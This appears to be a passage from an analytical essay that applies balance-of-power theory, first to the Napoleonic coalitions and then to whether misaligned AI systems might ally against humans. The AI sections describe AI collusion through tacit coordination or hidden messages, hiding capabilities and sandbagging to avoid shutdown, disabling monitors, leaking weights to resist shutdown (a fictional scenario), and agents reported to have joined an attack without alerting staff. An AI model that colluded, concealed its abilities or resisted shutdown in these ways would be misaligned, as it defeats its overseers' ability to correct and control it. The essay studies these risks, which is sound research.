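The balancing rate also depends on which decisions are listed. The list includes the exits of 1795 but not the moves that took states into the First Coalition. Adding Prussia in 1792, Spain in 1793, and Russia in 1798 and 1805 would raise the rate to 11 of 18, or 61%. Also adding the Austrian peaces of 1797 and 1801 and Russia's withdrawal in 1800 would lower it to 11 of 21, or 52%. Coding Prussia's 1792 decision as balancing would be questionable too, because revolutionary France looked weak that spring and Prussia seemed to be joining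 the stronger side.

The rate also depends on which states count as great powers. Prussia accounts for five of the fourteen decisions, and the book chapter *Assessment* (2015) argues that it was not a great power. It ranks Prussia, which had a small population and frontiers it could not defend, as the strongest of the second-tier states, a group that included Spain. Excluding Prussia and Spain leaves six decisions by Austria and Russia, four of them balancing.

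### Schroeder's reading

In *The Power of Power Politics*, Vasquez summarises Schroeder's evidence on these wars. Many states left the First Coalition after 1793, just when France's new strength should have kept them in it. Others went over to France after its victories, as when the Second Coalition was falling apart in late 1799. Schroeder concluded that hiding and bandwagoning were the main responses to Napoleon. In the exchange by Elman and colleagues, the two Elmans accepted much the same account of 1793–1813, in which states changed their policies once they saw how powerful revolutionary France was, often moving away from opposing it.

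The fourteen decisions don't quite support Schroeder's conclusion, since they split evenly between balancing and everything else. Including small states gives it more support. Bavaria signed with Napoleon in August 1805, before Austria invaded it, and gained territory and a royal crown from the war. Baden and Württemberg also sided with Napoleon that autumn. With those three added, 7 of 17 decisions, or 41%, were balancing, and adding the rest of Germany and Italy would lower the rate further. But as Fiammenghi said of Denmark and Saxony, the choices of such small states made little difference to France.

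Napoleon expected France's neighbours to behave as Schroeder says they did. *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes him in 1794 saying that once France had overwhelmed Germany, Spain and Italy would "fall of themselves." It also quotes Lazare Carnot, who organised the revolutionary armies, warning that taking more territory would only weaken France and "prepare an interminable war." Spain allied with France within two years, but the wars lasted another twenty.

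### Rosecrance and Lo's comparison with the Cold War

Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, made the strongest claim about the period. They argued that Napoleon threatened the international system at least as much as the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1989, yet states balanced against the Soviet Union and, at least until 1813, did not balance against Napoleon. They rejected the usual explanation that the Cold War system was bipolar and the Napoleonic one multipolar. In their view, both systems were bipolar in threat but not in power, so something else had to explain the difference.

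Rosecrance and Lo's own answer, as Whiteneck (2001) describes it in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, starts from the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. In their version the stag, which stands for the aggressor, is also a player. Before two threatened states can cooperate, the aggressor deals with each separately, offering a reward for staying out of the coalition and threatening punishment for joining it. It does this repeatedly, and each French victory made the next threat easier to believe. With no British army on the continent to help, taking the reward was a tolerable result for a state like Prussia.

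This fits Prussia in December 1805 very well but fits Austria badly. Austria went to war in 1805 and again in 1809 without France having attacked it first, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody balanced before 1813. Rosecrance and Lo's claim is easier to defend if they mean that the powers did not balance *together*. Prussia stayed out in 1805, Austria stayed out in 1806, and in 1809 Prussia was neutral while Russia was formally France's ally. Napoleon did not have to fight Austria, Prussia and Russia at the same time until August 1813.

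The Cold War comparison has another weakness. Most of the alliances against France broke up after France defeated one of their members in battle. The Soviet Union never defeated a NATO member in battle, so nobody knows whether West Germany or Italy would have signed a separate peace after losing a campaign.

### British money and British leadership

Whiteneck wrote his article against Rosecrance and Lo. His main objection is that states mostly went over to France after fighting. He says the case for bandwagoning would be persuasive if they had done so before any fighting. He lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition. Seven followed losses in battle, an invasion or an occupation. He attributes one of the other three to a quarrel over Poland, one to Tsar Paul's hostility towards Britain and one to the threat of a French invasion.

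His dates need checking before anyone uses them as data. He has Prussia leaving the war in 1793, but it left in 1795. He also has Prussia declaring war alongside Austria in 1809, which it did not do, so a dataset that copied this error would count a balancing decision that never happened.

Whiteneck thinks Britain is the missing part of the story. British subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–1812, and British troops fought on the continent from 1793 to 1798 and from 1808 to the end. He sets out the effect as a pair of games between France and a continental state, in which 4 is the best outcome for a player and 1 the worst. In both games France does better by threatening than by offering rewards, whatever the other state does. The continental state therefore has to choose its response to a threat:

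| The continental state's choice when France threatens it | Without active British support | With active British support |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the coalition | 2 | 1 |
| Join the coalition | 1 | 4 |

In Whiteneck's games, the state joins if it has British support and stays out otherwise. He chose the numbers himself, so the games clarify his argument but don't test it.

The decisions of 1812 do test his claim, and they count against it. British troops had been fighting in Portugal and Spain for almost four years, and Britain had kept up its subsidies, yet Austria and Prussia both signed alliances with Napoleon. They changed sides in 1813, after he had lost an army in Russia. France's strength had changed much more than Britain's commitment. British money probably helped states that already wanted to fight. It would be surprising if it did more, since Schweller reports that Walt found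 little evidence in the Middle East that aid alone buys allies.

Whiteneck also describes states that joined the coalitions as bandwagoning with Britain in the long run, because he sees Britain as the leader of the international system and France as its challenger. Britain had spent fifty years building a network of trade agreements that covered 54% of world trade by 1786, and its allies expected to keep profiting from it. If a coder makes Britain the target, the same seven decisions that counted as balancing become bandwagoning, and the five alliances with France become balancing. The balancing rate then falls from 50% to 36% (5 of 14).

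But a long-standing trade network is a weak explanation for who fought whom. France joined the network by treaty in 1786 and went to war with Britain seven years later. The continental governments had a more immediate reason to worry about France, whose armies could reach Vienna and Berlin. The label "bandwagoning with Britain" also oddly implies that Russia was balancing against British power when it allied with Napoleon in 1807, just after losing to him.

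### Counting the coalitions

Other scholars, including Waltz, are impressed that coalitions kept forming against France. Whiteneck counts five led by Britain, and the usual numbering goes up to seven. If a study counts wars, balancing is close to universal, because some group of states opposed France in each one. This is a fair description of the system but a poor guide to how any one state behaved.

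A measure based on time spent at war falls between the two. Whiteneck reports that between 1792 and 1815 Britain was at war with France for 22 years, Russia for 13½, Austria for 13, Spain for 10 and Prussia for 8. If the wars lasted 22 years, the four continental states fought France for 44½ of a possible 88 state-years, or 51%. The Russian figure must be too high, because Russia's wars with France in 1798–1800, 1805–1807 and 1812–1815 add up to about six years. Using six years would lower the rate to 42%.

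Frendem offers a reason the coalitions were so often incomplete. A great power has to watch its neighbours as well as the would-be hegemon, and it can't use the same soldiers against both at once. In 1795 Russia and Austria were dividing what remained of Poland, and Prussia wanted its army in the east.

Frendem also estimates how dangerous it would be for a state to join France. He assumes France could win a war for hegemony once its side had 55% of the great powers' soldiers. By his figures for 1792–1797, France and Austria together had 57%, so Austria would have risked its independence by joining France. France and Prussia together had 50%. This difference may partly explain why Austria balanced in three of its four decisions and Prussia in only two of its five, although the armies had changed a great deal by 1812.

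Frendem also allows for half-measures, which a table of single codes can't show. Austria's 30,000 men in 1812 were a small part of its army, and its foreign minister, Metternich, privately assured the Russians that the force would not grow. Frendem would call that partial bandwagoning. He codes Austria's conduct after the battle of Leipzig in October 1813 as partial balancing, because Metternich kept pressing for a peace that would have left Napoleon on the throne and France's border on the Rhine. If partial balancing counts as half, even the final coalition scores three and a half out of four.

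## Applying the definitions to AI systems and humans

Waltz's and Walt's definitions gave the same totals for the Napoleonic wars, but they may give different totals for AI systems, because people disagree about who would be strongest and who would threaten whom. Anyone forecasting that misaligned AI systems would ally against humanity therefore has to choose a definition before looking for historical evidence.

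Coders can treat AI systems as parties to an alliance without deciding whether the systems have inner lives. They can infer a system's preferences from what it reliably does, as Mohseni (2026) does in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*.

### Ruthenis's argument

Ruthenis was answering a safety proposal. Suppose several companies build AI systems of similar ability, and nobody has made sure that the systems share human goals. The systems probably don't share one another's goals either, so humans might set them to supervise each other and reward them for reporting misconduct. Ruthenis expects the systems to conspire instead, and describes three technical ways they could do it:

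- Systems that reason very well would reason alike, so each could work out what the others would do and follow a joint plan without any communication. Ruthenis compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate rooms.
- They could build a successor whose goals are a weighted mix of their own and hand it their resources. Humans could not join this deal, because they don't know how to write their own goals into such a system or check whether someone else has done so.
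- They could hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text or code.

Ruthenis finds all three plausible but thinks the argument holds without them, because it depends on how quickly and how often the parties can negotiate. In Ruthenis's story, two hostile industrial nations both want a tribe's territory. In return for protection, a member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe, and they understand each other better. Before the tribe's next meeting, the other nation has learned of the plan and made the first nation a better offer. The two nations share the gains, though they still hate each other.

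The commenter who objected that colonial powers mostly fought one another also thought that native peoples' choices had mattered, and suspected that the choice of colonial allies was part of the reason the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. There are historical examples for both sides. European powers fought repeatedly over North America, but in the 1880s and 1890s they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. Africa shows that rivals can combine against a weaker party. Showing that they usually do would require listing the occasions when rivals met a weaker people and counting how often they combined, fought over it or took local allies. Neither Ruthenis nor the commenter did this.

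Another commenter doubted that AI systems would have the opportunity to conspire. Engineers can run a system so that it handles one request, keeps no memory of it and receives no information about who sent it. That would make conspiracy much harder, but developers also sell systems that work continuously. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of a coding agent that can work for several hours through thousands of steps.

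### Why dividing up the weak is not balancing

Ruthenis's colonial powers were not balancing in Waltz's sense, because they combined against the weaker side instead of joining it. They were not balancing in Walt's sense either, because the tribe did not threaten them.

Schweller's bandwagoning for gain is a closer fit. When France, Spain and Austria allied in 1508 to divide up Venice's territories, they behaved much like Ruthenis's industrial nations. The fit is still loose, because a state that bandwagons joins a side that is already stronger, while equal partners in a partition create the stronger side by combining.

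The label determines which evidence is relevant. If AI systems would ally against humanity because humans are weak and own things the systems could use, a finding that threatened states usually balance does not support the forecast of such an alliance. It may even be evidence against the forecast, since a state that balances worries about what its strongest partner will do after they win. The relevant cases would be partitions, such as those of Venice, Poland and Africa. Counts of balancing are relevant only if the AI systems are themselves threatened.

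### Waltz: who is strongest

Suppose humans act as one party and there are two AI systems, X and Y. At first, humans hold 60% of the total power, X holds 25% and Y holds 15%. Later, humans hold 15%, X holds 55% and Y holds 30%.

| Alliance | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y against humans | X and Y balance | Y bandwagons with X |
| Y and humans against X | Y bandwagons with humans | Y and humans balance |

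Waltz's theory predicts that AI systems will ally against humans only while humans are the strongest party. Once one AI system is strongest, the theory predicts that a weaker one will side with humans. Many warnings about AI systems uniting against humanity describe a time when humans are already the weakest party and, by Waltz's reasoning, most likely to find an ally.

Waltz also required that the actors wish to survive and be free to choose. Many AI researchers expect goal-seeking systems to meet the first condition, because a switched-off system cannot pursue any goal. This expectation is part of instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and similar aims are useful for almost any goal. Whether AI systems are free to choose is more doubtful. A system that runs on its developer's computers under constant supervision resembles a client king with no choice of allies, so its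 failure to join a coalition is little evidence for or against Waltz's theory.

Strength is hard to measure. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. Treating humans as one party is also a large assumption. If the strongest actor is one government with its own AI systems, Waltz's theory predicts that other governments and other AI systems will combine against it.

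### Walt: who can shut down, retrain or destroy whom

One of Walt's measures of threat is nearness, which for an AI system would mean access to its hardware and its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves. By that measure, the greatest threat to a system is often its own developer, who can shut it down or retrain it to have different goals. Two misaligned systems at different companies may therefore face different threats, and neither has a reason to help the other just because the other's developer has power over it.

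AI systems would have a common threat if humans acted together, for instance through a government order to shut down all advanced systems. Humans and AI systems can also grow more afraid of each other. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans do best to trust an AI system that would lose by confronting them, and to shut it down pre-emptively if it would gain. A system that expects humans to reason this way has grounds to see them as dangerous, even if they have made no hostile move.

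But another AI system may be the greater danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether one AI system or many will dominate, model a system that attacks every potential rival as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where lag time is how far the second system's development trails the first's. If preparing an attack takes ten days, preparing a defence takes six and the lag is five, the second system is finished, because ten is less than eleven. With a lag of three days, it has its defence ready after nine and survives. A system facing a rival with a long lead would have good reason, on Walt's account, to ally with humans who could restrain that rival. The model can't show whether it would do so, because it assumes that AI systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

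*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an alliance that fits Walt's definition fairly well. Agent-4, a misaligned American system, expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China, the copy makes a pact with Deep-1, another misaligned system, and the two merge their operations so closely that neither can gain by betraying the other. After the American president orders Agent-4's shutdown, it spreads its weights online and offers its services to foreign governments.

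Agent-4 is balancing against the people who can shut it down. Deep-1 is harder to code as balancing or bandwagoning. Without the pact it would probably end up powerless beside the United States, which suggests it joins out of fear, but it also gains new abilities and may share in the spoils. Both sides of the resulting conflict include humans and AI systems. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, refuse American terms and start using Agent-4, many of them because they fear American dominance. The United States has an aligned system, Elara-3, on its side. The scenario shows how such an alliance could form, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often one would.

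Perceived intentions matter as well as abilities. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models responded more to what they perceived than to material power, which fits Walt's theory better than Waltz's. A developer known to preserve old systems might seem less threatening than one that deletes them, even if both have equal power over their systems.

### Schweller: who offers gains

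Several writers on AI safety argued about gains in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which reposted a critique of an earlier AI takeover scenario. Lukas Finnveden thought that if every superintelligent system were misaligned, the systems would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils."

The commenter GideonF replied that one system might do better by helping humans defeat the others. Humans might offer it 80% of all future resources, compared with the third it would get if three systems shared equally. Ruthenis answered that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, so the system would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis added that if humans asked the system for tools to check its compliance, it would supply tools that didn't work.

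Tom Davidson thought humans had some advantages as partners. They can make promises through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AI systems plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have less reason to trust one another. Davidson noted that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. A single defector could also expose the plot. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer a large share, and expected the AI systems to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making deals, while humans might not. But he thought a small offer could be enough for a system that gains little from more resources.

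The disagreement depends on the plot's chance of success, the size of the humans' offer and how much the system trusts humans to keep their word. Suppose a system values resources in proportion to their amount, gets nothing from a failed plot and is sure that humans would win with its help. If a plot by three systems is certain to succeed, each expects a third of the resources. An offer of 80% from humans is better only if the system thinks they are at least 42% likely to keep their word (1/3 ÷ 0.8). If the plot has a 60% chance of success, each plotter expects 20%, and the human offer is better if that likelihood is above 25%. If humans offer only 10%, the plot is better in both cases, even if the system trusts them completely.

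Ruthenis's objection therefore matters less than it first appears. It concerns whether the AI system would cheat humans, but which side the system chooses depends on whether it expects humans to cheat it. A system that planned to betray humans later might still help them defeat its rivals now. Coders would record this as an alliance with humans, though humans would be unwise to rely on it. Ruthenis also assumes that AI systems can verify one another's promises. That is plausible for systems of equal ability, but a weaker system could be as helpless against a stronger one as humans would be.

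Rivals may also compete for what humans produce. In one of Thompson's models, a superintelligent system can take everything from the humans in its area, but those humans then move some of their production to a rival. Suppose the system gets 10 units now and 2 in each later period if it takes everything, or 6 in every period if it takes less. It does better by taking less if it values the next period more than half as much as the present one, since (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. Thompson notes that humans lose this protection if the systems collude, so his result applies only if they don't ally and can't be used to predict whether they will. Mohseni adds that competition among AI systems can raise humans' share only up to the value of what humans contribute, and that this value falls to zero as AI systems stop needing them.

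### Hiding and arming alone

A misaligned system may neither balance nor bandwagon but hide, behaving as its developers want until they can no longer stop it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes an incentive for future AI systems to conceal their true objective until humans could not interfere. Outsiders can see when a state hides, because it declares neutrality or withdraws, but an AI system that hides looks like one that sides with humans.

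A researcher who observes ten obedient systems might record all ten as aligned with humans. If four of them are waiting for a chance to escape, that record describes their conduct accurately but leads to a wrong forecast. Studies should therefore record conduct and probable motive in separate columns, as with the Nazi-Soviet pact.

Concealment doesn't establish a system's motive either. Mohseni considers a case in which humans would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If a capable system expects to lose less by hiding its ability than it would gain by continuing to operate, it does better to appear weak, whether or not it is aligned. Many systems might then underperform on the same tests without any agreement among them or common plan against humans.

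A system could also gather computing power or improve itself, which resembles a state building up its army. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models' preferences in diplomacy, counts an increase in internal capabilities as balancing when the increase is a response to a rising power. That condition is important for AI systems because more computing power helps with almost any goal, so acquiring it isn't evidence that a system is responding to humans.

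### What would count as joint balancing

A coder who wants to test the forecast could require four things:

1. At least two systems with different goals take part. A thousand copies of one system with the same goals are more like an army than an alliance.
2. Humans can shut down, retrain or destroy the systems, and the coder has established this before looking at how the systems respond.
3. The systems act to reduce that danger, for example by disabling monitoring or moving copies beyond human control.
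4. Each system's conduct depends on what the other does or is likely to do.

The fourth requirement excludes parallel behaviour. In the 2025 comments, Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Such systems could all resist shutdown because of their similar training, without coordinating. Similarly, if two states separately build up their armies against a neighbour, each balances internally, but they have not formed an alliance.

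Researchers can test for dependence by changing the information one system has about the other. If system A disables its monitor in 30% of trials whether or not system B is present, B makes no difference and A is acting alone. If the rate is 30% with B but 5% without it, that is evidence of coordination, though researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations, such as B's output causing A to make mistakes.

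Ruthenis's first technical route, in which similar systems follow a joint plan without communicating, is the hardest case for this test because a search for messages would find nothing. But such a plan still depends on each system's expectations about the others, so researchers could test for one by telling A that B reasons quite differently. If A then stops resisting, its earlier resistance was probably part of a tacit plan. If A keeps resisting, similarity alone explains the pattern.

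| Conduct | Code |
|---|---|
| Two systems with different goals, both facing shutdown, help each other escape | Joint balancing |
| Ten systems resist shutdown, whatever the others do | Separate resistance |
| One system lies to save another, which does nothing in return | One-sided help |
| Two systems that face no danger steal resources and share them | Alliance for gain |
| Two systems follow every instruction | Compliance, motive unknown |

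Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that models schemed to protect other models from shutdown. Those models belong in the third row unless the models they protected did something in return.

Larger alliances should leave more evidence. Goldstein suggests that AI systems might begin with strikes at companies that use their labour, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later set up mutual protection and taxes. Pooled money and mutual protection would be good evidence of an alliance, because it makes sense for each member to contribute only if the others do too. They would not show that the alliance was directed against humans, since AI police forces could also protect systems from other AI systems.

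### Coalitions of humans and AI systems

Another reply to Ruthenis was that many systems would be partly aligned. Systems that care somewhat about humans could unite around that shared concern, while fully misaligned systems would share only their opposition to the first group. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union shared few of the other Allies' values, and fear of a common enemy was enough to make it join them after Germany attacked it.

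Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would be safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant system would probably be misaligned, while about 10% of a large population would side with humanity. Even if all the systems were misaligned, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. But they could also become civilian casualties of a war between AI systems. A small state has influence only if a larger one wants something from it, such as territory, votes or troops, so humans would need something to contribute.

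According to the commentary on the AI Futures Project scenario, aligned systems in such a conflict could draw on human support, including computing power, and would be telling the truth when they argued that they were aligned. Misaligned systems could attack where attacking is easier than defending, and would not have to wait for human permission. If permission takes days and an attack takes hours, the aligned coalition could lose even with more computing power.

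### Bargaining and law instead of conflict

AI systems that ally with each other do not have to fight humans. Goldstein starts from a standard model in which war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some bargain is better for both. If AI systems and humans each have a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side can expect 40% from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Any split that gives both sides more than 40% is better than war. An alliance among AI systems would raise their chance of winning, and so get them better terms, but it would not in itself make war more attractive than a deal. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1's successor use their combined strength to negotiate three-quarters of the resources beyond Earth.

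Goldstein thinks war between humans and AI systems is a serious risk. The two sides may disagree about who would win. If humans put their own chances at 90% and the AI systems put theirs at 60%, humans demand at least 72% of the resources and the AI systems at least 48%, for a total of at least 120%. Humans may also refuse a bargain because they expect AI systems to grow stronger and demand new terms. Some disputes are hard to settle by compromise, because an AI system that accepts an off-switch gives up the power it would need to defend the rest of the deal. Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

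Others would rely on law. As Mohseni reports, Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AI systems rights to hold property and make contracts, so that humans and AI systems both profit from continued trade. They exclude the most capable systems, which may need nothing from humans. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters most, and that humans could live under it on income from what they own.

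Mohseni's objection is that such arrangements last only while humans have leverage. In Mohseni's model, an AI system that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

share of resources humans need < share of output the system would lose without human cooperation + share humans could destroy in a conflict

The condition fails if humans need 10%, but the system would lose 5% without them and they could destroy only another 2%, because the total of 7% is less than 10%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that negotiation relies on a balance of power, and compares superintelligent systems to an invasive species that outcompetes the native one. Mohseni asks who would enforce a law that still bound AI systems after humans had lost their leverage. The enforcer would have to be either another AI system, whose own goals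 would then matter, or a constraint inside the system, which is a form of alignment.

Legal rights could still affect whether AI systems ally. A system whose survival the law protects has less reason to balance against humans in Walt's sense, and it could lose those rights by joining a plot. These rights would do less to deter systems that want to divide up what humans own, unless the law could still punish them for trying.

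## Turning historical counts into a forecast about AI systems

A forecaster can test how much the choice of cases matters by keeping Walt's definition fixed and changing only the set of cases used to calculate the rate of balancing. In this test, humans are the threatening party because they can shut AI systems down, and an AI system balances if it joins a coalition against them.

### Five systems and two rates

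Suppose five companies each run one misaligned AI system, and each system joins the coalition with the same probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly *k* of them join is

C(5, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* systems out of five. If *p* is 80%, the chance that exactly three join is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 20%. Adding 41% for four and 33% for five gives a 94% chance that at least three join.

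| Outcome | *p* = 80% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None joins | 0.03% | 33% |
| At least one joins | 99.97% | 67% |
| At least three join | 94% | 6% |
| All five join | 33% | 0.03% |

Both values of *p* come from the invented history of 60 threatened states, in which 12 balanced and three bandwagoned. Balancing therefore made up 80% of the 15 alignments and 20% of the 60 opportunities. Using this history and correct arithmetic, one forecaster could conclude that a majority of the systems would almost certainly unite, and another that a majority almost certainly would not.

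The 20% rate is the right one here because an AI system can stay out. A forecaster who uses 80% assumes that all five will take a side. Applied to five systems, the per-opportunity count gives an average of one system against humans, 0.25 on their side and nearly four on neither, so a low chance of joining the coalition does not mean a high chance of helping humans.

The forecaster also has to say how long an opportunity lasts. Each of the 60 states faced its threat for ten years, so the 20% rate is per decade. If an AI system had an independent 20% chance of joining on each of five occasions, it would have a 67% chance of joining at least once.

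If one system controls most of the computing power, whether that system joins may matter more than whether three of the five do. At the lower rate, the chance that it joins is 20%, over three times the chance that a majority does.

### When the systems decide alike

The calculation assumes that each system's decision is independent of the others, which is doubtful if their developers used similar methods and data, and more doubtful still if some of the systems are copies. A simple way to drop the assumption is to suppose that, with probability *c*, a single shared decision settles the matter for all five, and that otherwise each decides separately. The chance that all five join is then

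*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^5

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two systems' decisions. When *c* is 0, the systems decide independently, and when it is 1, they always act alike.

| *p* | Correlation | None joins | At least three join | All five join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.03% | 94% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 10% | 87% | 56% |
| 80% | 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 0 | 33% | 6% | 0.03% |
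| 20% | 0.5 | 56% | 13% | 10% |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |

With *p* at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 makes a coalition of all five about 300 times more likely, even though each system's own chance of joining is still 20%. The correlation also raises the chance that none will join. With *p* at 80%, correlation slightly lowers the chance of a majority, because the systems are more likely to all abstain.

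Existing models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These results make independence a poor default assumption, but the 0.77 figure doesn't belong in the table, because sharing a mistaken forecast is very different from joining a conspiracy.

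Systems may also take their similarity into account if they have information about it. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game's description left out similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers also tested the models with a score for how similar the other player was. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by 60–80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at higher scores.

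The reasoning behind the cooperation is that a similar player will probably make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. A player that thinks the other will match its defection with probability *b* expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 from defecting. Once *b* reaches 50%, that is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Kundu and colleagues found that the models mostly justified cooperation by their own gain and rarely by the welfare of both players. Similar systems could therefore cooperate against humans without any loyalty to one another.

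Larger groups are harder to hold together this way. If each partner in a group of five follows a system's choice 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four partners follow it only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). In the experiments, too, similarity increased cooperation much less when the game had more than two players. This is some evidence against Ruthenis's idea that many similar systems could follow a joint plan without communicating, at least for models of this kind.

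### Choosing a history

A forecaster who uses real states instead of the invented ones has to decide which of them resemble AI systems, because different cases suggest opposite forecasts. Levy and Thompson found that great powers often allied against a state threatening to dominate Europe, but more often allied with the leading sea power than against it.

Humans resemble a threatening land power if they can reach the AI systems' hardware and intend to shut down or retrain the systems, and a leading sea power if the systems mainly want what humans supply, such as electricity, chips and paying customers. If the pattern for sea powers held, stronger humans would face fewer and smaller coalitions. The sea-power comparison seems closer while AI systems depend on human infrastructure and most of them face no immediate danger. A general shutdown order would make humans more like a threatening land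 power such as Napoleonic France.

The ancient systems that Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth studied often ended with one power, such as Rome, dominating the rest. These cases suggest that the other actors would fail to unite against such a power, because each would leave the risk to others or accept a separate deal. That is reassuring if humans are the dominant power and AI systems would have to unite against them, but alarming if an AI system is the rising power and humans and the remaining AI systems would have to unite against it.

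None of these records gives a value for *p* that can be used directly, and even one well-documented period gives a wide range. The fourteen decisions about Napoleon gave a balancing rate of 42% or 88%, depending on which ones the coder left out. If five systems decided independently, the chance that at least three would join would be 35% at the first rate and 98% at the second.

Averaging the candidate rates understates the chance that all five systems join. Suppose a forecaster thinks the land-power record implies a *p* of 80% and the sea-power record 20%, both invented figures, and considers the two records equally likely to apply. The average rate is 50%, which gives a 3% chance that all five join. But that chance is 33% if the land-power record applies and almost zero if the sea-power record does, so the correct figure is about 16%. Uncertainty about which record applies has the same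 effect as correlation, because the same record applies to all five systems.

### How AI systems differ from states

To make a historical count, a coder has to know how many actors there are, which is hard with an AI system that can run as thousands of copies. In 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them began working together, about 700 took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and none alerted OpenAI's staff. The share that took part in the attack is about 58% if the coder counts only the agents that worked together, but at most about 3.5% if the coder counts all of them, assuming there were at least 20,000.

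A coder who treats agents running on the same model as one actor would record no alliance. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, raise a similar possibility, that the agents saw the whole group as their "self," in which case an agent that sacrificed for the group was not helping anyone else. The agents also were not balancing in Walt's sense, because they were trying to do well on a test rather than to escape a threat from humans.

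Developers can also change what AI systems want, whereas Prussia could defeat Austria but not change its aims. A developer that discovers one of its systems joining a coalition can retrain that system and its other systems, so the rate may be very different next time. The new rate could also be misleading if retraining removes the systems that resist openly and leaves those that hide their resistance.

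The possibility of being switched off gives a system a reason to fear humans, but a system that humans switch off before it finds partners can't join any. States under threat usually keep an army and a government long enough to negotiate. But a system with a copy running elsewhere may lose little when humans shut one copy down, whereas a conquered state can't carry on from another continent with its territory and population intact.

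Waltz treated the wish to survive as a fixed condition for states, but current models do not show it steadily. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models acted more strongly to preserve themselves when another model was present. If a system's wish to survive depends on whether other systems are present, a forecaster cannot treat it as fixed. More capable systems may value survival more consistently, because a system that plans far ahead has more to lose from a shutdown.

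Waltz's other condition was anarchy, but AI systems mostly work inside companies, under laws and budgets that humans enforce. Historical rates of balancing would therefore apply better to AI systems that had escaped human control than to those still under it.

These differences are too large for any of the historical rates to apply to AI systems. The reasons states balanced or held back may apply better, because an AI system can also face a nearby threat, depend on a rival for trade, or wait for others to act.

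### Asking models what states should do

Tests of language models avoid the analogy with states only if their questions are about the models' own behaviour. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, instead tests what models advise governments to do. It includes 100 scenarios about alliances, each with two answers. One answer is always balancing, and the other is bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, power maximisation in 33 and buck-passing in 31.

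The benchmark codes the answers as follows:

| Answer | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Balancing | Makes a marginal increase in its capabilities or joins other states to counter a possible threat |
| Bandwagoning | Aligns its policy with the strong or rising power |
| Buck-passing | Takes no action, hoping that others will respond |
| Power maximisation | Builds up its strength and acts aggressively to overturn the status quo |

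The researchers put different countries into each scenario, producing an average of about 122 versions per scenario. They calculated how often a model chose each answer within a scenario and then averaged across scenarios, so that scenarios with many versions would not dominate the result. They tested seven models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

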